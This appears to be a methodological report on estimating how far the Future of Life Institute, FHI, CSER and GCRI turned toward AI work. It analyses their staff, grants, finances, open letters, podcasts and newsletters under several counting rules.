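The 100% figure is too high, because the report describes highlights and individuals may have spent time on other subjects. The 18% figure is far too low, because directors of policy and policy researchers work on AI without having it in their titles. A figure above 60% seems most likely.

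Job titles also give a misleading trend. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* names 21 staff, only one with AI in their title. In July 2026, the institute's *Our people* page listed 38 people, including the chief executive, and four had AI in their titles.

| | 2023 | 2024 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff, without the executive director | 21 | 22 | 37 |
| AI in the title | 1 (5%) | 4 (18%) | 4 (11%) |
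| Policy team | 9 (43%) | 10 (45%) | 20 (54%) |

The share by title more than tripled in a year and then fell. Two of the three new AI titles in 2024 belonged to people already on staff. Anna Hehir went from program manager for autonomous weapons systems to head of military AI, and Hamza Chaudhry had been a US policy specialist. By 2026 the former AI safety summit lead, Imane Bello, was "Multilateral Engagement Lead", so she was no longer counted. James Petrie, who leads on "compute security and governance" (control over the computing power that AI needs), was never counted.

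The policy team's share is a better guide, and it rose by about 11 percentage points from 2023 to 2026, assuming that policy staff still worked almost entirely on AI in 2026. That assumption is needed because the staff page gives titles but not projects.

Staff duties can change while job titles stay the same. In 2023 the Futures program made a film about AI in nuclear command and gave its annual award to the makers of two films about nuclear war. In 2024 it gave the award to three pioneers of AI ethics and safety. Coding staff by job title alone would miss the program's shift towards AI.

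None of this covers the Future of Life Institute's volunteer period. The institute's *Past volunteers* lists eleven people from that time. The share of paid posts devoted to AI would mean little for those years, and calculating the share of people working on AI would require finding out when each volunteer served and what they did.

### CSER by theme

CSER's staff record, like its publications, starts too late to test for a change around 2015, but its later reports describe new researchers and their subjects. In its late 2018 report, CSER announced three postdoctoral researchers: Luke Kemp for foresight about extreme technological risks, Lauren Holt for biological risks and Asaf Tzachor for food security. In the report written in February 2020, it announced four more. Lara Mani, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Catherine Richards would work on global risk in general, and John Burden on the risks of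 artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

| Main theme | Hires, late 2018 | Hires, early 2020 | Academic staff, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment and food | 1 | 0 | Not clear |
| General | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Subject not clear from the staff page | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 13 |

The last column is based on CSER's staff page of January 2025 and leaves out five administrators. It lists Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield under AI, and the director and deputy director under general work. Six people have titles, such as "Research Associate", that don't mention a subject. The AI share is therefore at least 2 out of 13 (15%). It would reach 62% only if all six worked on AI, which is very unlikely at a center with this range of subjects. A coder could narrow the range by reading those six people's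 papers.

One of the seven hires (14%) was in AI. That is close to the 15% minimum for 2025, but the two figures don't form a trend because the 2025 figure covers all staff, not just new hires. A single grant for a "science of global risk" funded three of the four hires in 2020, so their subjects reflect that grant at least as much as any general plan.

AI was a more common subject among visitors than among new staff. Four researchers visited in the summer of 2019 and four more over the following autumn and winter. Four of the eight worked on AI or on weapons that use it. Adding all eight to the hires announced in February 2020 would raise the AI share from one in four to five in twelve, or 42%.

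CSER also has high staff turnover. Of the seven people hired in 2018 and 2020, only Mani was still on the staff list in January 2025. CSER's alumni list includes the AI researchers Ó hÉigeartaigh, Burden and Jess Whittlestone. Some of CSER's AI work left with them, which would lower its AI share even if the center kept hiring people to work on AI.

CSER's newest posts are split between biology and AI. Charlotte Hammer, an epidemiologist, became an assistant professor there in January 2025 and founded the IDEA Lab, an infectious disease group that lists seven other members, including three students, an affiliate and a visitor. Alexandru Marcoci, who was on the alumni list in January 2025, has since become an assistant professor of global risk and resilience specializing in AI. Counted as paid posts, the two offset each other, but counting every member of Hammer's group would make CSER appear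 to have turned sharply towards biology.

### GCRI and the problem of very small numbers

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the core team peaked at five people in 2021 and 2022. Each person was then 20% of the staff, so one hire or resignation could look like a change of strategy. Tony Barrett, the co-founder and director of research, left the core team in late 2024 for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security. That left only Baum, who was still the only staff member listed on the institute's page in January 2026.

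GCRI has one employee, Baum, so the AI share of its staff is either 0% or 100% under the primary-topic rule. Under the equal-split rule, it is an estimate of how Baum divides his time. GCRI reported five publications for 2024. Two were about AI: one on manipulating the values that AI systems learn from society, and one on whether large language models could take over the world. The others were about the origin of COVID-19, climate change and the value of diversity. If each took equal effort, the AI share was 40%, but this is the same as the publication share, so it adds no independent evidence.

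The share would also depend on one person's interests. In July 2026 Baum named the loss of democracy as a fundamental threat to the United States, alongside extreme catastrophe. If he spent half his time on that subject, GCRI's AI share could fall by half even if he still ranked AI the same against pandemics and nuclear war. For GCRI, a list of who worked there each year and on what is more useful than a percentage.

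## Counting money received and given

Money received and money given should be counted in separate series. A grant to a center shows what someone else was willing to pay for, and the center may have had little say in the subject, while a grant from a center shows its own priorities unless a donor set the terms. FHI, CSER and GCRI mostly receive money, while FLI both receives and gives it. Some grants belong in both series, such as the $1.8 million that FLI awarded to FHI researchers in 2015, but a combined total should count them only once.

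### FHI's income and its labels

According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. He also gives most of the amounts, which makes it possible to roughly classify the funding by stated purpose.

| Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | AI by label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Martin School, 2006 to 2012 | £1.3m | Multi-year support for the institute | No |
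| Oxford Martin School, 2012 to 2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change | No |
| Amlin, 2013 to 2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance | No |
| Private donors, before 2016 | £0.76m | Not given | Unknown |
| FLI, 2015 | $1.8m | AI research | Yes |
| European Research Council | €2m | Precaution under radical uncertainty | No |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.6m | General support | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £13.3m | Unrestricted | Unclear |

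Sandberg's percentages seem to cover only the first four rows, which add up to about £4.2 million. Adding the FLI and European grants, at roughly 2015 exchange rates, brings the total to about £6.9 million, of which 17% has an AI label. Yet between a third and a half of FHI's staff worked at least partly on AI in 2016, though the comparison is loose because the income covers more than a decade and the headcount a single year. FHI made its first AI safety hires before any of the AI-labeled money in the table arrived, so general funds must have paid for some of the AI work. A private gift may also have been meant for AI work, since FHI ran an "Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety", but Sandberg doesn't give the size of the gift.

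The AI label on Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to FHI overstates the AI share, since the grant also covered hiring a biosecurity specialist. The funder filed its general support for FLI, which totaled $626,000 from 2017 to 2020, under "Global Catastrophic Risks", according to its list of grants, *Future of Life Institute*. A coder would choose nearly the reverse of these labels, because FLI started out with AI as its main interest and FHI did not.

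The 2018 grant is larger than everything else in the table put together. AI makes up 74% of FHI's known income if the grant counts as AI money and 13% if it doesn't. This decision matters more than any choice among the four counting rules, and we can't settle it from the grant's label, because Sandberg describes the money as unrestricted.

Much of that grant was also never spent, so a series based on awards would show a large peak in 2018, while one based on spending would show a much lower peak spread over several years. Spending better measures what a center did, but awards are easier to find, and for FHI they are all that Sandberg provides.

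A center may use a restricted grant only for a purpose the donor has set. Sandberg quotes an early online comment explaining that a shortage of unrestricted funds made FHI chase academic grants and do work "less relevant to the important problems". Income from that period therefore understates how much FHI wanted to study existential risk of any kind. For example, Sandberg himself says the project Amlin funded "was not a natural fit".

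### CSER and GCRI

CSER is part of a university, so its income is harder to separate. Two of its grants are traceable, and both are general. One, the "science of global risk" grant, funded most of its 2020 hires. The other came in 2022 from the Future of Life Institute, whose *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists $1 million to the University of Cambridge for CSER and describes the center's work on existential risks without naming any of them.

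Neither grant counts as AI money under the AI-only or primary-topic rule. The equal-split rule would give FLI's grant a score of 0.25 if the coder uses CSER's own four research themes. The spin-off problem that affects paper counts also applies to money. Adding the £10 million behind CFI, the AI center that CSER helped to launch, would give a very different answer, because that sum is many times larger than FLI's grant.

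GCRI publishes no comparable breakdown of its income by subject, and the share received for AI work is unknown. Its annual reports are the obvious place to start. As with its staff, a list of grants and their purposes would be more informative than a percentage.

### FLI's donors

Elon Musk provided the seed funding for the Future of Life Institute's first grants, a 2015 round that the institute's *Finances* calls the first academic grant program in AI safety. AI's share of that round was therefore 100%, but the figure partly reflects Musk's interests.

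FLI also awarded more in this round than it spent in 2015. Its total expenses that year were $1.7 million, according to the tax filings that the news organization ProPublica collects in *Future of Life Institute*, and FHI's researchers alone won more than that. Either FLI paid the awards over several years or some of the money reached the researchers without passing through its accounts.

FLI spent about $11 million from 2015 to 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a huge amount of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. FLI reported $665.9 million in non-cash gifts that year, according to a summary of its filing in *Future of Life Institute*. It received only about $4.6 million in cash. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported a $4 million gift from Musk's foundation, which probably made up much of that cash.

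Estimates of the value of Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) differ. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a short item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, puts the proceeds at around $500 million and reports that Buterin had expected FLI to raise no more than $10 million to $25 million. This one gift makes up most of the total in any series of money received that includes 2021.

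FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional, so how it used the money is better evidence of its own priorities than the 2015 grants, whose subject a donor had chosen. According to BingX, Buterin now says he is no longer closely aligned with the institute because its focus moved from a wide agenda on existential risk to cultural and political advocacy around AI. He should know what he was told in 2021, but he is also a disappointed donor, and FLI's grants are better evidence of its focus.

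### What the $372.7 million was

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* report grants to charities of $372.7 million in 2022 and $9.9 million in 2023. Because 2022 accounts for 97% of the combined total, an AI share calculated from both years would depend mostly on where that year's money went.

At least half of it went to organizations that FLI had just set up. *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on the fundraising site Kindora, lists grants of $162.6 million to "establish" the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation, and describes both organizations as related to FLI. Kindora wrongly dates these grants to 2025. The Lightcone Foundation's 2022 tax filing, reproduced by the nonprofit database Siviq, lists the same $162.6 million as income from related organizations, and Cause IQ, another such database, includes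 the $25.0 million in the Future of Life Foundation's 2022 revenue.

Four of FLI's five board members ran the Lightcone Foundation in 2022. The foundation paid out $10 million that year, all to a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants later. The rest of its money stayed in investments. The money FLI gave Lightcone was therefore mostly a transfer of savings to a sister organization, and it was not designated for AI or any other subject.

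Three smaller grants to US organizations bring the traced total for 2022 to $191.8 million. The other $181 million doesn't appear in Kindora's list. Some of it may have gone abroad, but that is a guess, based on tax filings that list foreign grants by region without naming the recipients. Until someone traces this money, the AI share of the full $372.7 million is unknown, and it would be wrong to count the untraced part as either AI or non-AI work.

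The problem continues on a smaller scale after 2022. In *Future of Life Institute*, the grants database Grantable counts four grants to US organizations in 2023, and its figures imply a total of about $8.9 million. Among the grants that Kindora misdates to 2025, only one set of four adds up to that amount, and it includes another $6.5 million for the Lightcone Foundation.

| Year | FLI's revenue | Grants to charities | What distorts the figures |
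| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $549.5m | $13.4m | Buterin's gift; $10m of the grants went to a community foundation for "FLI's mission" |
| 2022 | −$85.6m | $372.7m | Losses on investments; at least half the grants went to related organizations |
| 2023 | $4.7m | $9.2m | About $6.5m of the grants went to the Lightcone Foundation |
| 2024 | $21.3m | $7.3m | $21.05m of the revenue arrived as investments |
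| 2025 | $45.4m | $26.7m | $45.2m of the revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation |

By 2025 the money was flowing back to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose *Financial Statements* for that year record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, more than 99% of its revenue. Adding the 2022 transfer to the grants FLI made in 2025 would therefore count some of the same dollars twice. The investments FLI received in 2024 probably also came from a related body, because its annual report puts that year's income at only about $85,000, the amount left after subtracting those investments.

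The table's 2023 figure of $9.2 million comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024. The earlier statements gave $9.9 million, and the difference equals the amount that the 2024 statements list separately as contracts and awards. Contracts and awards also account for the difference between the $8.4 million that FLI's annual report gives for 2024 grantmaking and the $7.3 million in the audit.

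A sensible rule is to ignore transfers between related organizations and count a grant when it reaches the outside group that will use it, whichever body pays. This would also include grants missing from the accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its *2023 Annual Report* lists sixteen grants totaling $8.6 million under the heading "Amount Recommended". Only one recipient, the Future Society, seems to be in FLI's tax filing for 2023, which lists $35,000 for it rather than the recommended $365,000. A donor-advised fund probably paid most of the rest.

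### Six grants under four rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) highlights six grants in its 2024 annual report. They total $4,153,724, and two of them fund work on both AI and other risks. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, received $1.5 million to study how AI affects other dangers. The Elders, a group of former leaders, received $294,160 for a project on long-term leadership. Its joint letter with FLI covered AI and three other threats.

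| Grant | Amount | AI-only | Equal-split | Primary-topic | Any-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1,850,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,500,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The Elders | $294,160 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Encode, a youth group on AI policy | $250,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tarbell, for journalism on AI | $150,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
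| University of Virginia, economics of AI | $109,564 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **AI share of the money awarded** | | 57% | 77% | 93% | 100% |
| **AI share of the money paid in 2024** | | 66% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| **AI share of the number of grants** | | 67% | 79% | 83% | 100% |

Under equal split, for example, AI money comes to $3,183,104, or 77% of the total. That is $2,359,564 in pure AI grants, $750,000 from half of the FAS grant, and $73,540 from a quarter of The Elders' grant.

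The FAS grant causes most of the spread. In *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the Federation of American Scientists says the project will cover AI's effect on nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security. Scoring the grant 0.5 counts AI as one subject and everything it affects as the other. A coder who listed five subjects would give the grant 0.2 and get a total of 66%. The primary-topic score is also debatable. If nuclear and biological risks were the main subject and AI only the cause, the primary-topic share would drop from 93% to 57%.

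The row for money paid uses FLI's 2024 tax filing, also on Siviq. By the end of the year, FLI had paid FAS $750,000 of its $1.5 million and the safe-AI association $1.5 million of its $1.85 million. The row assumes that FLI paid the other four grants in full. Under the AI-only rule, counting payments instead of awards raises the AI share by nine percentage points, because the largest mixed grant was only half paid. Under its accounting policy, FLI records unconditional grants when it promises them and conditional grants when the recipient meets the conditions, so the second half of the FAS grant was probably conditional. A long series needs one convention, and payments are the better choice where both figures exist.

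### What the highlights leave out

The same tax filing lists twelve grants to US organizations in 2024, worth $6.3 million. Unlike the highlights, the list includes grants unrelated to AI, with $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war and $169,000 for conserving biodiversity. The nuclear research grants came from a program that FLI announced in 2022, which covers urban fires, smoke, crops and food supplies. FLI said in 2023 that it had committed "millions of dollars" to the subject over three years.

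The largest item on the list is difficult to code. FLI paid $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to pass on to Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project (which works on public participation in governing AI) and more research on nuclear war. If the first three received the amounts in FLI's highlights, $1.78 million remains for the other two, in unknown proportions. If all of that went to nuclear research, AI was the main subject of 49% of the money on the list. The share rises to 77% if it all went to the Collective Intelligence Project. Both figures are well below the 93% from the highlights.

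The list leaves out about $1.0 million in foreign grants and $125,000 to individuals in the United States. Some of the money for individuals may be for the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which pay tuition, a stipend and research costs for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in "AI existential safety". FLI named nine fellows in 2022, four in 2023 and four in 2024. All of them work on AI by definition. Each fellowship runs for years, so counting only new awards would miss most of the cost.

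FLI's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 also describe selected grants, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| FLI's highlighted grants | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | $3.7m | $8.6m | $4.2m |
| AI-only | 12% | 80% | 57% |
| Primary-topic | 12% | 80% | 93% |
| Any-AI | 17% to 43% | 87% to 100% | 100% |

The ranges come from grants to organizations that study extreme risks in general, such as CSER in 2022 and the Existential Risk Laboratory in 2023. FLI doesn't mention AI in its descriptions of these grants, but the organizations do work on it.

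Between 2022 and 2023 the AI share rises steeply under every rule. In 2022 the largest highlighted grant was $1.1 million to Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project, and the only purely AI grant was $450,000 for a policy program at Berkeley. In 2023 most of the money went to technical AI safety groups and AI policy organizations. Between 2023 and 2024 the AI-only share falls by 23 points but the primary-topic share rises by 13, again because of the FAS grant.

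The 2022 figure should be treated with caution because it is based on five grants that FLI chose to describe and omits that year's nine AI fellowships. FLI's executive director also sat on the board of Wise Ancestors in 2025, so a strict rule against counting related bodies might exclude its grant. Without that grant, the AI-only share for 2022 would be 17%, which is still very low.

Together with the 2015 round, these figures suggest that FLI's giving went entirely to AI at first, with Musk's money, broadened for a time after Buterin's gift, and then became mostly AI again. That partly supports Buterin's complaint, because the institute's grant program was broader in 2022 than in 2024. It doesn't support the stronger claim that FLI started out as something else and later became an AI funder.

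For 2025, the subjects of grants are available but not the amounts. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight grants to institutions. Seven (88%) concern AI, including a fellowship for AI policy careers in Europe and a project on AI and the family. The eighth supports the Foresight Institute's work on hopeful visions of the future. FLI made many other grants that year through open calls for proposals, so AI's share of the $26.7 million total could be quite different.

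### Spending by function

FLI's published spending can't fill these gaps because it is divided by type of activity, not by risk. A campaign on AI regulation and one on nuclear weapons would both count as policy work, for example. In 2024 the categories were grantmaking ($8.4 million), policy work ($5.3 million), education and outreach ($2.1 million) and management ($1.6 million). For 2025 the institute switched to categories such as personnel, media and travel, which make it even harder to tell which risks the money went toward.

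AI's share of FLI's spending can still be estimated for 2024, because FLI's policy projects and main communications project that year all dealt with AI. If all the policy and outreach money counts as AI, and 49% to 77% of the grantmaking does, then AI accounts for about 73% to 88% of spending apart from management. This is probably a little high, since staff did some work on other subjects. It also assumes that the mix of US grants holds for all the grantmaking. But AI would be more than half of FLI's program spending even if only a quarter of the grant money went to it.

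Some of this spending pays for research that a count of grants would miss. FLI's best-paid contractor in 2024, Mithril Security, received $1.45 million for research and development on compute security, almost as much as FLI paid to its largest purely AI grantee. The difference between a grant and a contract is a legal one, and the series should include both.

### What other funders are buying

Grants from a funder that supports several of these centers can show whether the money available to them has moved toward AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most relevant, because much of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and sits on FLI's board. In 2024 it held a funding round, in which FLI took part, solely for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms in AI chips that would let outsiders verify or limit how people use the chips. Because that round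 was restricted to AI, it is weak evidence of the AI share in the fund's general rounds.

No reliable figure is available for AI's share of the general rounds, so a coder would need to classify the fund's recommendations by recipient and purpose. Two precautions follow from FLI's accounts. The coder should check how much each group received, because a recommendation is not a payment. The coder should also count any FLI contribution to a round only once, as either FLI's giving or the fund's.

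## Counting public communications

Public communications are the easiest of the four measures to collect, because centers want people to see them. They are the hardest to add up, because an open letter and a newsletter item each count as one communication, even though one may reach a thousand times as many people as the other.

### Items or reach

| Channel | What to code | Measure of reach | Main difficulty |
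| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letters | Each letter | Signatures | Totals keep changing |
| Newsletters | Each item, not each issue | Subscribers | Many items repeat papers or grants |
| Podcasts | Each episode | Listeners | Titles often hide the subject |
| Events | Each event the center organized | Attendance | Few events per year |
| Press coverage | Each article | Readers | Journalists choose the subject |
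| Social media | Each original post | Views | Large numbers of trivial posts |
| Mission statements | Each dated version | None | Very general wording |

If item *i* reaches *r* people and a fraction *a* of it is about AI, the reach-weighted share is

AI share = Σ(*r*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ) / Σ*r*ᵢ

A plain count, which sets every *r* to 1, measures what a center chose to talk about, while the weighted share is closer to what the public heard. The two are the same within a newsletter, because every item goes to the same subscribers (40,000 at FLI in 2023). They can differ greatly for open letters, where FLI's signature totals range from 110 to more than 130,000.

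### FLI's letters by subject

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists its letters from 2015 to February 2024. Other pages on its site add three more, including a June 2025 letter against a federal block on AI safeguards, which is linked from the institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016). The table leaves out lists of signatories, a speech read at the United Nations on behalf of earlier signatories, and what seems to be a duplicate entry for a letter by economists.

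| Year on FLI's site | Letter | Subject | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Research priorities for robust and beneficial AI | AI | 11,251 |
| 2015 | Economists on the effects of AI | AI | Not shown |
| 2016 | Autonomous weapons, from AI and robotics researchers | AI weapons | 34,378 |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | AI | 5,720 |
| 2017 | Autonomous weapons, from technology companies | AI weapons | 110 |
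| 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | AI weapons | 5,218 |
| 2018 | UN ban on nuclear weapons | Nuclear | 3,789 |
| 2019 | Autonomous weapons, from health workers | AI weapons | 276 |
| 2020 | Foresight in AI regulation | AI | Not shown |
| 2022 | Against reckless nuclear escalation | Nuclear | 998 |
| 2023 | Pause giant AI experiments | AI | 31,810 |
| 2023 | AI licensing, with the youth group Encode | AI | Not shown |
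| 2024 | Long-view leadership, with The Elders | Four threats | 2,672 |
| 2025 | Against a federal block on AI safeguards | AI | Not shown |
| 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | AI | 134,015 |
| 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | AI | Hidden |

The letter on research priorities came from the Puerto Rico meeting, and the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for developing AI, came from a 2017 conference in California. The 2025 statement went further than the 2023 pause letter by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe.

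| | 2015 to 2022 | 2023 to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 10 | 6 |
| AI-only, medium scope | 8 (80%) | 5 (83%) |
| Equal-split, medium scope | 8 (80%) | 5.25 (88%) |
| Any-AI, medium scope | 8 (80%) | 6 (100%) |
| AI-only, narrow scope | 2 or 3 (20% to 30%) | 4 or 5 (67% to 83%) |

Under the medium scope, AI already dominated FLI's letters before ChatGPT, and its share has hardly changed since. The narrow scope gives a very different result because four of the earlier letters are about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, a danger from existing or near-term AI, while most of the later ones are about advanced AI. A count that treats all AI work alike would miss this shift. The ranges reflect the letters on regulation from 2020 and 2025, which could be included or excluded under the narrow scope.

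The choice of a letter's main subject can be arbitrary. When the Future of Life Institute describes its letter with The Elders, it puts the climate crisis first and ungoverned AI last on its list of letters, but puts ungoverned AI first in its 2024 annual report. A coder who took the first-named threat as the main subject would code the letter as climate from the list and as AI from the report.

The dates need checking too. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the research-priorities letter on 11 January 2015, but FLI's list dates it 28 October. The list also dates the letter on banning nuclear weapons to June 2018, but its signatories describe nuclear arms as not yet prohibited by an international convention. The UN adopted a treaty banning them in July 2017, so they probably signed the letter a year earlier than listed. These errors barely affect a comparison before and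 after 2022, but they could easily put a letter in the wrong year of a yearly series.

FLI's records of its own letters are also incomplete. The open-letter archive in the Future of Life Institute's *Our content* has nine entries from 2015 to 2024, one of them a list of signatories, and omits the pause letter, the Asilomar principles and the letter on banning nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (2021) reports that FLI organized a letter in a German newspaper in which AI researchers asked politicians to lead on regulating autonomous weapons, but neither list includes it.

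### How one letter swamps the rest

Eight of the letters that FLI's list dates from 2017 to early 2024 have signature totals. Five are about AI, two about nuclear weapons and one about four threats. The pause letter has almost twice as many signatures as the other seven together. Under the AI-only rule, removing it changes the three possible measures as follows:

| AI share of the eight letters | With the pause letter | Without it |
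| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain count | 63% | 57% |
| Weighted by signatures | 85% | 60% |
| Weighted by the logarithm of signatures | 62% | 54% |

The signature-weighted share is 43,134 out of 50,593 (85%) with the pause letter and 11,324 out of 18,783 (60%) without it. The letter adds 25 percentage points to the weighted share but only six to the share in the plain count. Taking logarithms reduces the letter's influence, but the result is so close to the plain count that there is little reason to prefer it.

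The Statement on Superintelligence skews the count even more. It has 58% of the signatures on all letters since 2015 with known totals, and including it raises the AI share from 92% to 97%. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a March 2026 statement of principles for keeping people in charge of AI, had more than a million signatures by September 2026. Adding a million would bring the AI share above 99%, and all of FLI's nuclear letters together would account for less than 1%.

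Signature totals also vary. The website of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statement on Superintelligence* has shown 71,390 signatures, while FLI's open letters page has shown 106,385 and, in a later version, 134,015. These gaps may just reflect when each page was read. But FLI's figures also differ for letters that had mostly stopped collecting names. FLI reported over 33,000 signatures for the pause letter in its 2023 annual report but listed 31,810, and it reported nearly 4,000 for the letter with The Elders in the next report but listed 2,672. FLI checks signatures before publishing them, so the lower figures may be the verified ones.

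Signature counts also depend on how hard the organizers campaigned. The statement's total of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, its petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Ekō writes that the declaration's organizers asked for help to make it "the largest public campaign on AI in history". About 40 organizations also back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. A million signatures gathered this way reflect public concern and the partners' mailing lists much more than how FLI divides its attention. The 2017 letter had only 110 signatures, but it came from companies building AI and robots, whose support may have mattered more than that of thousands of private citizens.

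The plain count is therefore the better main series for letters. A weighted figure can accompany it, calculated with and without the largest letter, as with citations.

### FLI's podcast and newsletters

The Future of Life Institute's podcast is a better test than its letters because it has many more items and no single episode dominates. The institute published 19 episodes from July 2020 to June 2021. By title, seven (37%) are about AI, including interviews on inner alignment, drone swarms and whether AI can be controlled. Two more touch on AI, one about power and wisdom "in the Age of AI" and one about technology companies' influence on academic research. Three are about nuclear weapons, smallpox and climate change. The other seven cover general topics such as digital physics, consciousness, nonviolent communication and secular Buddhism.

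The any-AI share is 47%, and it would be higher if a coder listened to the general episodes, since guests such as Jaan Tallinn usually talk about AI. The share also depends on how the year is divided. All four episodes from July to mid-September 2020 are about AI, but only three of the next 15 are. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also made a separate 29-episode series, the AI Alignment Podcast, according to its podcast page. Counting that series could change the result for the years in which it ran.

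The four podcast episodes that the Future of Life Institute released between 20 March and 29 April 2026 are all about AI. They cover forecasting, the testing of AI systems, defenses against AI risk and the limits of AI in curing cancer. Four out of four is suggestive, but if the episodes were a random sample, the true share could still be as low as about 40%. Other subjects now come up through AI, since the episode on defenses discusses engineered pandemics and the one on cancer is about medicine. A coder cannot rely on the podcast's own labels to identify AI episodes, because it files these four under "Existential Risk" or "Technology & Future" and not under AI.

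The newsletters from 2021 give a similar picture of a mixed program. Nine items from six issues divide as follows:

| Issue in 2021 | Item | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Nominations for an award that first honored two men who averted nuclear war | Nuclear |
| March | Jobs in AI policy and autonomous weapons | AI |
| Summer | Article calling for a moratorium on autonomous weapons | AI |
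| Summer | $25 million grant program on existential risk | General |
| Summer | Podcast on the US military and climate change | Climate |
| October | Article on autonomous weapons | AI |
| November | Award for protecting the ozone layer | Environment |
| November | German researchers' letter on autonomous weapons | AI |
| December | Film about autonomous weapons | AI |

AI is the main subject of five of the nine items (56%), but none clearly belongs in the narrow scope. *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) introduced a sequel to *Slaughterbots*, FLI's 2017 film about small machines that hunt people. The policy jobs in *FLI March 2021 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2021) could also cover synthetic biology and nuclear weapons. The grant program in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2021) counts as general, although FLI later used part of its new money for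 fellowships restricted to AI. A newsletter can therefore make a center's work look broader than its spending is.

No coded set of Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletters from after 2022 appears to exist. The nearest substitute is FLI's home page from late 2026, which features four recent projects, all about AI: the Pro-Human AI Declaration, an assembly in Washington on the same theme, a campaign called Protect What's Human, and an index that grades AI companies on safety. FLI picks its featured projects to attract visitors, so they probably overstate AI's share of its communications.

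### FLI's events, awards and press coverage

FLI's launch event in 2014 was a panel on the benefits and risks of technology, with two geneticists among the speakers. Its main conferences since then, in 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2026, have all been about AI. The AI share of these events therefore reached 100% in FLI's second year and cannot rise further.

Most Future of Life Awards, which FLI gives to people who made the world safer without much recognition, have not been about AI. Early awards went to Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, who each helped to prevent a nuclear war (Gilgallon 2021, *FLI February 2021 Newsletter*). Later awards honored work against biological weapons, smallpox and damage to the ozone layer, and then films about nuclear war. Of the seven awards for 2017 to 2021, 2023 and 2024, only the 2024 award (14%) was about AI. Part of the reason is that the award recognizes past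 work, and humanity has had more escapes from nuclear war than from AI disasters. In the same years, about 80% of FLI's letters were about AI, so a coder who counted only one of these channels would get a very different estimate depending on which one they chose.

Press coverage leans heavily towards AI. In its 2023 report, FLI counted more than 1,300 articles that mentioned it in the six months after the pause letter made it famous. The report highlighted six pieces of media work. Five were about AI, and the sixth was an article about four threats, co-written with a former president of Ireland. In late 2026, FLI's home page linked to 25 press articles, at least 21 of them about AI, judging by their web addresses. Some covered AI together with another risk, such as one about chatbots and biological weapons. Two seem to be the same news agency story, which should be counted once.

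Op-eds are better evidence of a center's priorities than other coverage, since the center's staff write them, though editors still choose which to print.

### CSER and GCRI

CSER's regular updates to its readers suit a simple count. Six items from mid-2020 cover a magazine's front-page story about catastrophic risks, an article on using AI ethically against COVID-19, a submission on testing rules for high-risk AI, a panel on climate change, public appearances by Martin Rees, and CSER's monthly list of papers on existential risk. Only the submission is entirely about AI, and the COVID-19 article is partly about it. The AI share is 17% under the AI-only rule, 25% under equal split and 33% under the any-AI rule.

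These figures are close to the 21% for CSER's publications in 2018 to 2020, though with only six items the agreement may be chance. Two other items circulated with the six but described other organizations' work. One covered FHI's research on closing schools in the pandemic, and the other was an FLI podcast with Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell that discussed AI. Including both would raise the AI-only share to 25%. The main series should exclude such items, just as it should exclude outsiders' papers in the journal issue that CSER edited.

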